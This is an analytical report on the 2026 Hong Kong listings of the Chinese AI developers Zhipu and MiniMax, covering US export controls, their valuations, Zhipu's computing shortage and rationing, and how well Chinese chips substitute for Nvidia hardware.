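US rules also affected who could buy the shares. Since January 2025, the United States has restricted American investment in certain Chinese AI, chip and quantum computing companies. Zhipu excluded US investors from its offer, and its definition of them refers to these rules. MiniMax allowed large US institutions to take part. The rules are stricter for investments in companies on the Entity List, such as Zhipu, which may explain the difference. Zhipu could still raise money elsewhere, but it had fewer potential investors if computing costs used up its cash early.

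| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| On the Entity List | Yes | No |
| Main source of computing power | Rented from Chinese firms | Outside cloud services |
| Who provides chips for most customers | The customers | MiniMax, through its suppliers |
| Research spending compared with revenue | 8.4 times | 3.4 times |
| Gross margin | 50.0% | 23.3% |
| US investors in the share offer | Excluded | Large institutions allowed |

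*The financial figures are for the first half of 2025 for Zhipu and the first nine months for MiniMax.*

Zhipu was more exposed to US policy than MiniMax. It could not easily buy American hardware, it spent more on research relative to its revenue, and its claim of no material harm depended on the US not changing its rules. MiniMax had more freedom to choose suppliers, but higher inference prices would have hurt its profits sooner. The difference between them was likely to shrink as Zhipu moved more of its business to the cloud.

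### What executives said at the debuts

Company executives were upbeat about computing when the shares began trading. Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, pointed to falling costs. Zhipu had told investors that it expected better software to reduce the computing needed for each request. It also hoped to negotiate lower prices by running its models on many kinds of hardware.

The accounts available at the time showed little sign that this was improving profits. Computing fees for serving customers rose from RMB8.5 million in the first half of 2024 to RMB35.8 million a year later. Revenue grew at the same pace, so the fees stayed at 18.8% of revenue. The cloud margin fell from 28.6% to -0.4% over the same period. The cost of each token may still have fallen, if Zhipu's prices fell faster or customers used more tokens for the same money. But shareholders gain from cheaper computing only if the company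 keeps some of the saving, and its competitors' costs were presumably falling too.

Yun Yeyi, MiniMax's chief operating officer, presented low spending as a strength, saying that the company had spent only about $500 million. That is close to the $450 million MiniMax spent on research from 2022 to September 2025, but well below its total operating expenses. Those were at least $585 million, made up of $405 million by the end of 2024 and $180 million in research alone over the next nine months. Yun may have meant cash spent, which would exclude share awards and other non-cash costs.

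The figure suggests that MiniMax could build competitive products cheaply. It is weaker evidence that scarce computing power was not a problem, because a company that can't get more chips will also spend less. MiniMax still had assets worth more than twice what Yun said it had spent, so a lack of money probably wasn't the only limit on its spending.

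## Why investors bought the shares all the same

*AI large-model company Zhipu gains more than 13% in HK debut* (Wang, 2026) reports that the public applied for 1,159 times as many Zhipu shares as the company had initially set aside for them. That amounts to about HK$252 billion of orders for HK$217 million of stock. MiniMax's offering was even more oversubscribed and drew roughly 420,000 public bidders, about one for every 18 people in Hong Kong, according to Caixin's *MiniMax's Hong Kong IPO Oversubscribed 1,848 Times as AI Frenzy Builds* (2026).

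These figures exaggerate how much people wanted to invest. The average MiniMax bid was worth around HK$900,000, although the minimum was HK$3,333. Bidders knew they would get a small fraction of what they asked for, so they asked for more. Many probably hoped for a quick gain, which didn't require an opinion on China's chip supply. Fortune (2026) reported that shares in the chip designer Biren had risen 76% on their first day in Hong Kong a week earlier. Anyone who received 20 MiniMax shares and sold them at the first day's close made a profit of about HK$3,600, more than the shares had cost.

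### Institutional demand and the first days of trading

Orders from institutions are better evidence of what informed buyers thought. Much of the money in both offers came from cornerstone investors, which commit to a fixed purchase before the listing and agree not to sell for a set period. Zhipu's 11 cornerstone investors put in more than HK$2.98 billion of the HK$4.35 billion it raised, according to Linklaters. MiniMax's 14, including Alibaba and the asset managers Aspex, Eastspring, Mirae Asset and E Fund, committed about HK$2.7 billion, Liao reported.

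More than 460 institutions bid for the rest of MiniMax's offer. PE Insights' *GIC and Baillie Gifford back MiniMax in $619m Hong Kong AI IPO*, citing Bloomberg's sources, reported that the buyers included the Singaporean state investor GIC; Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's oil fund; and the British asset managers Baillie Gifford and Schroders. MiniMax stopped taking institutional orders a day early. Bloomberg's *MiniMax Plans to Price IPO at the Top* (2026) reported that the company had told investors it would sell at the top of its price range, which it did. MiniMax also increased the offer by about 15%, to HK$4.8 billion.

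| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | HK$116.20 | HK$165 |
| Public applications compared with shares first set aside | 1,159 times | More than 1,830 times |
| Cornerstone investors' share of the money raised | 69% | 56% |
| Close on first day | HK$131.50 | HK$345 |
| Gain on first day | 13% | 109% |

Press reports differed on demand for MiniMax's public offering, with figures ranging from 1,209 to 1,848 times the shares available. The figure in Yu's *MiniMax shares double in Hong Kong debut after US$619m IPO* is probably the most reliable, because the article came out after the official results were due.

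Zhipu's debut was modest by that month's standards. Caixin's *China’s Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026) reports that the shares briefly fell below the offer price, while two other technology companies that listed the same morning opened more than 30% higher. Zhipu rose another 20.6% the next day, according to RTHK's *MiniMax share price doubles on Hong Kong debut* (2026). Wang reported for AFP that by 21 January Zhipu's shares had gained 80% since the listing and MiniMax's had gained more. If the 80% is measured from the offer price, Zhipu was trading at about HK$209.

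These prices came from trading in very few shares. After cornerstone investors took their allocations, Zhipu's offer left about 12 million shares for other buyers, less than 3% of the company, and MiniMax's left about 4%. Lock-ups also usually stop most earlier shareholders from selling straight after a listing. The first prices therefore mainly reflect what the most eager buyers would pay. Investors who thought the shares too expensive could do little except stay away, because there were few shares to borrow and sell short.

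### The case for buying

The best argument for buying the shares was revenue growth. Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than four times that of a year earlier, and MiniMax's rose from nothing in 2022 to $30.5 million in 2024. *MiniMax and Zhipu’s stellar Hong Kong IPOs supercharge China’s AI ambitions* quotes a report in which HSBC analysts Liu Yiran and Zhang Heng pointed to this growth. They expected 2026 to be the first year in which Chinese businesses gradually moved their spending from models and computing power to applications, which would help developers make money faster.

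The growth continued at least to the end of 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Zhipu's revenue for the year rose 132% to RMB724 million and MiniMax's rose 159% to $79 million. But scarce chips would remain a problem even if HSBC's forecast is right, since wider use of AI applications also means more inference.

Buyers also had few alternatives. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private, and most of China's other large models belonged to groups such as Alibaba and Tencent, whose shares depend mainly on shopping, games and advertising. An investment manager at Fosun Asset Management told Caixin that this scarcity added to the excitement about Zhipu and MiniMax but also made them harder to value (*In Depth*, 2026). Scarcity can explain a high price without justifying it, and this scarcity would disappear as more developers listed.

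A third reason was that Chinese developers seemed to achieve a lot with little money and few chips. Zhipu charged about $3 a month for its coding assistant, far less than Anthropic charged for its equivalent, and chairman Liu Debing told Bloomberg that low prices would win users around the world. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the time, more than 20 times as much as Zhipu and MiniMax combined. The two companies' shares looked cheap by comparison if they could build nearly as good a product for far less.

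Tang Jie encouraged this view in an internal letter that Zhipu released on the Thursday it listed, saying its latest model, GLM-4.7, had brought the company in line with leading international models. Two days later, he warned that China's gap with the United States might be widening. Both statements can be true, since one concerns a company's model and the other a country's progress, but people who bought on the first day had heard only the encouraging one.

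Tang Heiwai, an economist at the University of Hong Kong, gave Wang two further reasons for optimism. He thought China's engineers and cheap electricity would make it more resilient than the United States as an AI power. Engineers can partly make up for scarce chips by finding more efficient training methods, but cheap electricity helps much less. An H200 uses about 0.7 kilowatts, so running one for a year takes about 6,100 kilowatt-hours. At an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $600, while the chip itself costs tens of thousands of dollars. If a developer needs twice as many chips because the domestic ones are weaker, even free electricity would not offset the cost of the extra chips.

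Government support was another attraction. In January Beijing announced plans to use three to five general-purpose large models in manufacturing by 2027 and to increase the supply of computing power. Zhipu, whose shareholders included several local government funds, might reasonably hope to benefit. But it would be competing for those few places with Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, which all have their own models.

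### Whether US controls protect Chinese developers

Some investors saw the controls as an advantage for Chinese suppliers. Caixin (2025) argued that limits on foreign chipmakers allowed domestic ones to gain market share. Revenue at Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, grew more than fortyfold in 2025, and shares in two others, Moore Threads and MetaX, rose 425% and 693% on their first days of trading in Shanghai.

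The argument works much less well for Zhipu and MiniMax, because they buy computing power rather than sell chips. When US controls keep Nvidia out of China, Cambricon has one fewer competitor, but Zhipu loses a possible supplier. Zhipu has some protection at home from US models, but that comes from Chinese regulation and US developers' decisions about where to sell, neither of which would change if the chip controls were lifted.

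MiniMax earned most of its revenue abroad, so it had even less to gain from a protected home market, yet its shares rose much more than Zhipu's. Yu described MiniMax's debut as a sign that enthusiasm for Chinese AI had spread from hardware makers to software firms. Investors may not have asked whether the reasons for buying chipmakers also applied to model developers.

### Doubts about price and profits

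Caixin's *Three Tech IPOs Debut in Hong Kong With Mixed Performances* (2026) reported that several institutions skipped Zhipu's offer because of its price, HK$116.20 a share. On the eve of the listing, Zhipu's shares were trading only about 6% above the offer price in the grey market, where investors deal informally before the official debut. MiniMax's were up by as much as 22% at the same stage.

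Poe Zhao thought there was a bubble, but distinguished this from "bubble risk", because developers of large models do need a lot of capital. Zhao expected neither company to make a profit "any time soon" (Wang and Forster, 2026, *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI*). Profit would require much cheaper computing and much more demand to spread the cost across.

The export controls matter most to shareholders through Zhao's first condition, because they make computing in China more expensive. An investor worried about profits could therefore be worried partly about the effects of the controls, even without mentioning them.

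Among the other doubters, Shengyun Lu, a consultant, told Wang and Forster that a listing pays for research but also gives early investors a way out. Chu Yen-Min of KGI, an investment adviser, warned that technical progress could quickly make such companies obsolete. Xu Yang of Tiger Brokers cited high valuations, low survival rates and cross-border regulation. Yang Zhilin, whose company Moonshot AI had just raised more than $500 million privately, told staff on 31 December that private markets were still the more efficient way to raise money. Moonshot had more than RMB10 billion in cash, so it could match Zhipu's resources without listing.

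Most commentary around the debuts focused more on losses and competition than on sanctions. Before the listings, Osawa described them as a test of investors' appetite for unprofitable start-ups still looking for sustainable revenue. Caixin's account of Zhipu's debut covered its losses, computing costs and competition from DeepSeek. Zhipu's workforce fell from about 1,000 to 800 after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. Wang and Forster mentioned Zhipu's Entity List designation in one sentence, next to one on Disney's lawsuit against MiniMax. Yu and RTHK did not mention the controls in their reports on MiniMax.

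By 21 January, after Tang Jie's warning, Wang was naming both export controls and profitability as the main obstacles. The original buyers had already bought their shares by then. But the earlier silence about export controls doesn't prove that they ignored the risk, because Zhipu had been on the Entity List for a year and they may have thought the risk was already well known.

### What Zhipu's share price assumed

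Zhipu was worth HK$57.9 billion (about RMB52.5 billion) at its first close, roughly 170 times its 2024 revenue of RMB312.4 million. That value was about 115 times its revenue for the 12 months to June 2025, and 73 times its full-year 2025 revenue, which Zhipu had not yet published.

Even the lowest of these requires years of rapid growth. Suppose a buyer wants a return of 15% a year for five years and expects the shares to trade at 10 times revenue by then, which is still a high price for most software companies.

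- Zhipu's market value would have to double to about RMB106 billion.
- At 10 times revenue, it would need annual revenue of about RMB10.6 billion in 2030.
- Starting from RMB724 million in 2025, revenue would have to grow by about 71% a year.

The consulting firm Frost & Sullivan expected China's market for large language models to reach RMB101.1 billion in 2030, so Zhipu would need more than 10% of it, up from 6.6% in 2024. If Zhipu kept its 2024 market share, its revenue would be about RMB6.7 billion and the buyer would earn less than 5% a year. This calculation also excludes any new shares Zhipu sells to cover its losses, which would reduce existing shareholders' stakes.

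This price left little room for a sanctions discount. A buyer who saw a 30% chance that a chip shortage would halve Zhipu's 2030 revenue would expect a 15% loss, and so should pay 15% less, or about HK$112 a share, which is below the offer price. To justify paying HK$131.50 anyway, the buyer would have to expect growth of about 77% a year without a shortage.

Nobody could forecast Zhipu's revenue accurately enough to tell 71% from 77%, and analysts' valuations differed by far more than 15%. The price could have included a discount for sanctions, masked by very optimistic growth forecasts, or no discount at all. Douglas Kim valued Zhipu at HK$223 a share, or 100 times sales, which implies revenue of about RMB890 million, nearly three times the 2024 figure and more than Zhipu's actual 2025 revenue.

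Citic Securities was more cautious about MiniMax, valuing it at 30 times its 2026 sales based on a comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic. At that multiple, MiniMax would have needed about $456 million of revenue in 2026 to justify its first-day value, nearly six times its 2025 revenue.

### Why MiniMax was worth more than Zhipu

Zhipu and MiniMax had almost the same value at their offer prices. After a day of trading, MiniMax was worth nearly twice as much, at HK$106.7 billion, according to *MiniMax sees market value cross HK$100b after shares jump 100% on debut* (Wang, 2026).

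| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Value at offer price | About HK$51 billion | About HK$51 billion |
| Value at first close | HK$57.9 billion | HK$106.7 billion |
| First-day value compared with 2024 revenue | About 170 times | About 450 times |
| First-day value compared with 2025 revenue | About 73 times | About 173 times |

One possible reason is that MiniMax was not on the Entity List, so it could buy US hardware more freely than Zhipu. But investors knew this before the offers closed. If they valued it highly, MiniMax should already have had a higher valuation at its offer price. The price range may have prevented this, since MiniMax sold its shares at the top of the range and could perhaps have charged more.

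Other listings also suggest that being on the Entity List did not by itself deter investors. BIS had added Biren and Moore Threads to the list in October 2023, and their shares still soared. They are an imperfect comparison with Zhipu because they design chips, so they gained customers from the controls as well as losing suppliers.

Sanctions may have had more effect by reducing the number of potential buyers. Zhipu had excluded US investors from its offer, while MiniMax let in large US institutions under an exemption called Rule 144A, as its lawyers, Davis Polk, confirmed in *MiniMax Group HK$4.8 billion IPO*. This gave MiniMax more potential bidders. Steven Leung of the broker UOB Kay Hian suggested to Yu that some money may have been leaving US shares at the time because of worries about an AI bubble.

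The exclusion can't explain the whole difference, though. The large gap in value emerged during trading on the exchange. US rules on investment in Chinese AI companies restricted purchases there less than in Zhipu's offer, because they exempt shares that already trade publicly.

MiniMax's business is probably a better explanation. It sold mainly to consumers abroad, which gave it a larger potential market than Zhipu, which sold to Chinese businesses and public bodies. MiniMax had only 0.3% of global model revenue in 2024, according to Caixin (2026), so investors could imagine it growing many times over. Its revenue was also growing slightly faster than Zhipu's, but not by enough to justify a multiple more than twice as high. Speculation and the small number of shares available could account for much of the remaining difference. Marvin Chen of Bloomberg Intelligence told Yu it was still too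 early in China's AI boom for investors to pick winners and losers easily.

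## How short of computing power the two companies were, and why

On 21 January 2026, Zhipu announced that it was short of computing power and would limit new subscriptions to its coding assistant. From 23 January it cut daily sales of new subscriptions by 80% and gave existing users priority, according to Wallstreetcn's *Demand is too hot! KNOWLEDGE ATLAS AI is in urgent need* (2026). Users had been getting error messages and slow answers at busy times since Zhipu released its GLM-4.7 model. At the time of the announcement, Zhipu's shares were up 80% since the listing, and public applications for them had closed just over two weeks earlier.

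Zhipu had told investors only that US sanctions caused it no material harm. That could still be true if the shortage had another cause, although people who had warned about scarce chips could point to the shortage as proof.

Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax publishes how much computing power it can use, so outsiders have to judge from other signs. Slow service and limits on sales are the strongest evidence of a shortage, because a company with spare capacity would rather serve customers than turn them away. Higher prices and larger computing bills are weaker evidence, since any company with a popular product might report both. Delayed model releases are also hard to interpret, because training can go wrong for many reasons.

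### Zhipu's rationing and price rises

On 12 February Zhipu raised the price of new coding subscriptions by at least 30% to cope with rapid growth in users (Li and Cash, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises*). It released the weights of its next model, GLM-5, the same day, and traffic jumped within hours. A few days later Zhipu publicly asked computing providers worldwide to become partners. CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* (2026) describes queues, delays and stuttering, even though Zhipu had limited sales and repeatedly added domestic chips.

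Zhipu also charged more to businesses and developers whose own programs use its models through an API. It priced GLM-5 at $1 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* called this expensive compared with earlier GLM versions and other Chinese models, although Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost five times as much for input and nearly eight times as much for output. Zhipu raised its API prices by 83% over the first quarter, and requests still grew by about 400%, according to Particle.news' *Zhipu Reports 132% Revenue Growth and Wider Losses in First Post-IPO Results*.

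Zhipu gave investors two explanations for the price rises. In its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under its then legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, it acknowledged a computing shortage since February and presented the higher prices as proof that customers valued its technology. Both explanations are probably partly right. A company short of chips has to ration or charge more, but higher prices only last if customers can't easily get something as good for less. Alibaba and Baidu were raising prices too (Gordon, 2026, *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze, and a new word*), so Zhipu's customers had fewer cheap alternatives.

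Zhipu took on new business despite the shortage. In March it launched a subscription, the Claw Plan, to benefit from the boom in OpenClaw, an open-source program that uses an AI model to carry out long tasks on someone's computer. The plan passed 400,000 subscribers within 20 days, so Zhipu must have had or found some capacity for them.

Zhipu opened its coding subscription to all users in August, according to Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), which suggests that some form of limit had lasted about seven months. On 13 November, Amplifying, a site that tracks AI coding tools, found Zhipu offering promotional prices, with a weekly usage allowance for each tier. Zhipu had abolished first-purchase discounts in February, so the return of discounts suggests that the worst of the shortage had passed.

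### Computing costs in Zhipu's 2026 results

Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026 was RMB953.9 million, five times that of a year earlier. Its cloud business grew from 15.2% of revenue to 86.5%. The company's direct costs rose more than sevenfold, mainly because of computing fees, and its gross margin fell from 50.0% to 26.4%.

Cloud sales were already much less profitable than installed models. If both businesses had kept their margins from the first half of 2025, the shift to the cloud alone would have cut the overall margin to about 8%. The cloud margin instead rose from -0.4% to 24.6%. The fall in the overall margin is therefore not good evidence that chips had become more expensive.

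But most of that improvement came before the shortage. Zhipu's annual and half-year figures imply that its cloud margin was already about 22% in the second half of 2025. It then rose by only two percentage points while Zhipu was sharply raising its prices.

Zhipu also reported in its interim results that its average API price had risen by about 101% since the start of the year and that its inference cost per token had fallen by 80%. If both changes had applied to all cloud sales throughout the half-year, the margin would have been above 90%, rather than 24.6%. Some of the changes probably came late in the period or after it. Subscribers who pay a flat fee may also have used many more tokens, which would raise Zhipu's costs without raising its revenue. Either way, the cost of serving customers grew almost as fast as cloud revenue, so the higher prices added little to the margin.

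Zhipu was also paying for more of its computing in advance. Its prepayments for computing services and other items rose from RMB116 million at the end of 2025 to RMB1,244 million six months later. Buyers often prepay when suppliers can choose between customers, though some do it for a discount. Zhipu's unpaid computing bills nearly doubled to RMB1,427 million over the same period, so at least some suppliers still gave it credit.

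### MiniMax's growth without rationing

Demand for MiniMax's models also rose quickly. In February 2026 customers used more than six times as many tokens a day on its M2 series of text models as in December, and use of its coding subscription grew more than tenfold, according to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Yet MiniMax mentioned no shortage or limits on sales in its half-year results. While Zhipu was raising prices in February, MiniMax was advertising the low price of its new M2.5 model, which cost one dollar for an hour of continuous use at 100 tokens per second.

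MiniMax may have coped better partly because its models need less computing power. M2 uses about 10 billion parameters for each token, compared with 32 billion for Zhipu's GLM-4.5, so M2 needs less than a third as many operations to process the same number of tokens. This makes it harder to attribute the difference between the two companies to the US Entity List.

MiniMax's margins suggest that growth was still expensive. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that the company's gross margin rose from 12.1% to 17.9% in a year, and credits more efficient infrastructure. But the margin for 2025 as a whole was 25.4%, which implies about 34% in the second half of that year, so it almost halved in the first half of 2026. MiniMax does not report margins by product, so the cause of the fall could be lower prices, higher cloud bills or the growth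 of its business services, which went from 30% to 63% of revenue in a year.

The table compares each company's first half of 2026 with the six months before.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Up 79% | Up 140% |
| Direct costs | Up 111% | Up 197% |
| Gross margin | Down from 38% to 26% | Down from 34% to 18% |
| Research spending | Up 34% | Up 131% |
| Limits on new subscriptions | Yes | None reported |

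*The figures for the second half of 2025 are full-year results minus first-half results.*

MiniMax's research spending is the strongest evidence that it could get computing power. The company attributed most of the year-on-year increase to cloud services for training. In the first half of 2026 it spent $297 million on research, almost as much as Zhipu's $317 million. Higher prices may explain some of the increase, but a company with a hard limit on its computing power would have struggled to more than double its research spending in six months while also tripling its direct costs.

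MiniMax was also preparing for much more use. Its founder, Yan Junjie, expected token volumes to grow by 10 to 100 times, according to KrASIA's *MiniMax's ARR tops USD 150 million*. In the first half of 2026, the company's prepayments and similar assets rose from $17 million to $266 million, and its property and equipment rose from less than $2 million to $75 million. Hsiao (2026) reported in *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure* that the company set out in July to raise HK$16 billion, partly for AI infrastructure.

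One weakness for MiniMax is its dependence on Alibaba, which supplies it with cloud services and owns some of its shares. In August the two companies agreed to revise the yearly limits on those services up to 2028, according to MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026). They also raised the limit on what Alibaba could spend on MiniMax's models in 2026 from $0.65 million to $7.5 million. But Alibaba also develops its own Qwen models, so if its cloud business runs short of chips, it will have to choose between supplying customers such as MiniMax and supplying its own researchers.

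### How much serving users takes away from training

Zhipu's customers used an average of 4.2 trillion tokens a day in November 2025, before the shortage. Suppose that GLM-4.5, which Zhipu had released that summer, processed all of them. According to its technical report, the model has 32 billion active parameters, meaning those it uses for each token, and Zhipu trained it on 23 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per token for inference and six for training then gives:

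- **A day of use:** 2 × 32 billion × 4.2 trillion ≈ 2.7 × 10²³ operations
- **The training run:** 6 × 32 billion × 23 trillion ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations

About 16 days of use would therefore take as many operations as training the model. The number of parameters cancels out, so the result depends only on how many tokens the developer trained on and how many its customers use.

This calculation gives an upper bound on the operations needed to serve customers, for three reasons. First, many customers use smaller models. If GLM-4.5-Air, which has 12 billion active parameters, had processed all the tokens, it would have taken 44 days to match the operations used in the GLM-4.5 training run. Second, coding assistants repeatedly send the same files and instructions, and the provider can store ("cache") much of the work from the first time. If four-fifths of the tokens came from a cache and needed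 almost no computation, the 16 days would become 82. Third, if the count includes tokens processed on customers' own machines, Zhipu did not have to supply the chips for them.

Zhipu's growth in 2026 suggests the true figure is well below this upper bound. Token use on its cloud platform rose more than 40-fold between the start of the year and the end of August. By the same calculation, a 40-fold rise from 4.2 trillion tokens a day would require about 300,000 Nvidia H200s running constantly. Zhipu reported using a cluster of just over 100,000 domestic chips for inference, which are generally slower than the H200. Unless it had a lot of other hardware, most of its tokens must need far less computing than the calculation assumes.

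However, counting operations understates how long inference occupies a chip. When a model writes an answer, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so it completes fewer operations per second than in training. The training figure also leaves out failed experiments and most of the work after a model's first stage of training. The calculation can show only that a few weeks or months of serving customers can use as much computing as training a major model.

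Zhipu's accounts show roughly how it divided its computing in practice. It reported that each renminbi spent on computing, for training and inference together, brought in about 14 times as much cloud revenue as a year earlier. Cloud revenue grew 28-fold, so spending on computing must have roughly doubled. The estimate below starts from the RMB780 million that Zhipu paid its five largest suppliers in the first half of 2025, and treats all the direct costs of its cloud business in 2026 as computing.

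| RMB million | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All computing | 780 | About 1,560 |
| Serving customers | 36 at most | About 620 |
| Research | About 740 | About 940 |

On these figures, serving customers rose from less than 5% of computing spending to about 40%, and accounted for three-quarters of the increase in spending. The 2026 share would be somewhat lower if smaller suppliers were included. So Zhipu was probably still using less than half of its computing to serve customers, whereas Lin Junyang had said Chinese developers used most of theirs for this, but its share was rising quickly. Spending on research computing still grew by about a quarter, although higher prices could explain part of that.

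Zhipu kept releasing models despite the shortage, with six versions from GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.3 in about 11 months, though GLM-5.5 later ran late. The shortage may have influenced what kind of models it trained. GLM-5.3 has the same design and size as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu improved it by spending a month on more post-training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Zhipu said that this stage currently offers the largest gains and that it wanted the best model possible "under current data and compute constraints". A developer might improve an existing model for sound research reasons, or because it could not spare the chips to train a larger one from scratch.

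### Demand, money and the worldwide shortage

Demand is the best explanation for when Zhipu's shortage began. US controls had been in place for years, and Zhipu had been on the Entity List for 12 months, but it started limiting sales only after a popular new release. OpenClaw then increased demand further, because it works through long tasks and calls a model many times for each one. Few companies would have reserved enough computing for 40 times as much use, and Zhipu's contracts with suppliers generally ran for one to four years.

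US developers with far more chips have also run short of computing power. Sam Altman said in February 2025 that OpenAI had run out of GPUs, and Anthropic introduced weekly usage limits for its subscribers that August. Rationing at Zhipu is therefore weak evidence of the effect of export controls, unless something made its shortage worse or harder to fix than those at US developers.

Lack of money does not convincingly explain the rationing in January. Zhipu had about RMB12.5 billion available, counting its cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, the listing proceeds and RMB5.2 billion in unused bank credit. That is about 20 times the direct costs of its cloud business in the first half of 2026. Money may have mattered more for long-term plans, because committing to years of computing fees is risky for a company with large losses. Both companies were preparing to sell shares in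 mainland China, partly to pay for computing, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026).

The funding gap between the United States and China is much larger. Gordon reported that Alphabet spent $94 billion on capital investment in 2025 and Meta $75 billion, compared with $17 billion at Alibaba and less than $12 billion at Tencent. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 alone, more than 45 times what Zhipu raised in its listing. Zhipu and MiniMax rent from Chinese cloud companies, so low investment by those companies can leave them short of computing power even when they can pay for it. The export controls may contribute to that low investment, since a cloud company may invest less if it can't buy the chips it wants.

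Memory chips were also scarce worldwide in 2026, which made AI servers more expensive. Zhipu blamed "persistent global supply constraints on compute". The worldwide shortage affects US developers too, but US controls on high-bandwidth memory also prevent Chinese chip designers from freely buying the most advanced memory from foreign makers, even if they offer more money.

### What Washington and Beijing each contributed

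The US controls make a shortage harder to fix. A US developer that runs out of capacity can order more Nvidia chips or rent them from any cloud company that has them, although it may have to wait. Chinese companies have to rely on Chinese chips, data centres abroad or US hardware from grey markets, according to Gordon. The controls also limit the supply of Chinese chips.

There is some direct evidence that the export controls affected Zhipu. Citing three people with direct knowledge of the plan, Liu and Osawa reported in *China's AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip* that Zhipu was considering designing its own AI chip, as growing demand and US export controls made computing a tighter constraint. Zhipu did not blame the controls in its interim results. It listed disruption or price changes at computing suppliers among its main risks, as it did in the prospectus, but not the Entity List. Zhipu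 had told investors that the sanctions did no material harm, which gave it a reason to emphasise global supply instead.

Beijing also contributed to the shortage by discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20 in the second half of 2025. Without that pressure, more H20s might have been running in Chinese data centres by the time Zhipu started turning customers away. Zhipu could not easily have bought the chips itself, but the companies that rent it computing power might have.

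It is harder to blame either government's decisions in January 2026 for the first round of rationing. The new US policy on the H200 took effect eight days before Zhipu cut its subscription sales. Even if both governments had allowed unlimited purchases that day, suppliers would have needed much longer than eight days to deliver and install the chips, so the decisions could only have affected how long the shortage lasted.

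The evidence suggests that Zhipu was seriously short of computing power for its customers from January, and that the shortage had eased by August. Zhipu would probably have run short even without the US export controls, because demand grew so fast. The controls probably made the shortage longer and more expensive, but the published figures don't show by how much. The figures also don't show that the shortage reduced Zhipu's overall revenue, because it forced Zhipu to turn away subscribers but also helped it charge the remaining customers more. Zhipu's claim of no material harm looks weaker than it did in December 2025, although its accounts don't disprove it.

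The evidence for a shortage at MiniMax is much weaker. Its margin could have fallen because it had to pay more for computing or because it cut prices to win customers. MiniMax expanded its services and research without announcing any limits, so any harm from US controls in this period probably came from higher costs rather than a loss of supply.

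## Whether Chinese chips and overseas rental can replace imported chips

Zhipu and MiniMax can't freely import Nvidia chips. Their two main substitutes are chips designed in China and Nvidia chips rented in data centres abroad. By late 2026 Chinese chips were good enough to serve Zhipu's customers on a large scale, but training a large model on them still cost much more. Renting abroad was the better option for training until 19 November 2026, when a new US rule restricted it.

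### Why training costs more on Chinese chips

The simplest difference is speed. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, peaks at roughly 780 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's H200 reaches 989 trillion and its newer B200 about 2,250 trillion. Chinese practitioners at a Shanghai AI conference in July 2026 put Huawei's chips about two generations behind, and one called them "less than H100", according to Asia Society. The H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip with the same peak speed as the H200 but less memory.

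Memory matters because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. A common training method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, including the parameter itself and a record of its recent changes. A model with 3 trillion parameters needs about 48 terabytes, which would fill about 340 H200s (141 gigabytes each) or 750 of Huawei's older 910B chips (64 gigabytes each). The chips must also hold the data they are processing, so the real numbers are higher.

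When more chips share a model, they spend more time exchanging results, and the group as a whole breaks down more often. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. A developer with three times as many equally reliable chips would face about one every hour. Huawei is responding by building bigger and better-connected systems. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 chips and, according to Huawei's published figures, has the peak speed of about 4,100 H100s. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the conference for Asia Society, called this approach expensive but viable for training, and much less effective at reducing the cost of each token in inference.

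Switching to Chinese chips also takes engineers' time, because most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and have to rewrite and retune parts of their code for each Chinese chip. Graylin counted that time among the burdens of the controls.

Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, gave Wang the estimate that training on domestic chips takes two to four times the computing power. The amount of arithmetic in a training run depends mostly on the model and its data, not the chip. Su presumably meant that a developer has to pay for two to four times as much chip capacity because more of it sits idle. If Zhipu did all its research computing on domestic chips in the first half of 2026, at a cost of about RMB940 million, the same work could have cost RMB235 million to RMB470 million on Nvidia chips at the same price per unit of capacity. The saving would be smaller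 if Zhipu already used some Nvidia chips or got a discount on Chinese ones.

The disadvantage will probably last for several years. Graylin cited congressional projections that China would make an equivalent of the H200 in 2028, by which time Nvidia will have newer chips. Graylin's Chinese contacts thought usable domestic extreme ultraviolet lithography machines were about five years away.

Chinese chips also carry a legal risk outside China. In May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei had probably produced its Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D in breach of US controls, and that anyone using them without permission might also break the rules. A data centre operator in Beijing can ignore this warning more easily than one in Singapore that also wants to buy from Nvidia. Chinese chips are therefore a poor substitute for a company that needs computing power close to customers abroad.

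### Which models used Chinese chips

Zhipu's and MiniMax's technical reports and release notes name chips for only some of their models:

| Model | Chips | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-Image (Zhipu, January 2026) | Huawei Ascend | Training |
| GLM-4.6 (Zhipu, September 2025) | Cambricon and Moore Threads | Inference |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu, February 2026) | Seven Chinese families, including Huawei's | Inference |
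| MiniMax-01 (January 2025) | 1,500 to 2,500 Nvidia H800s | Training |
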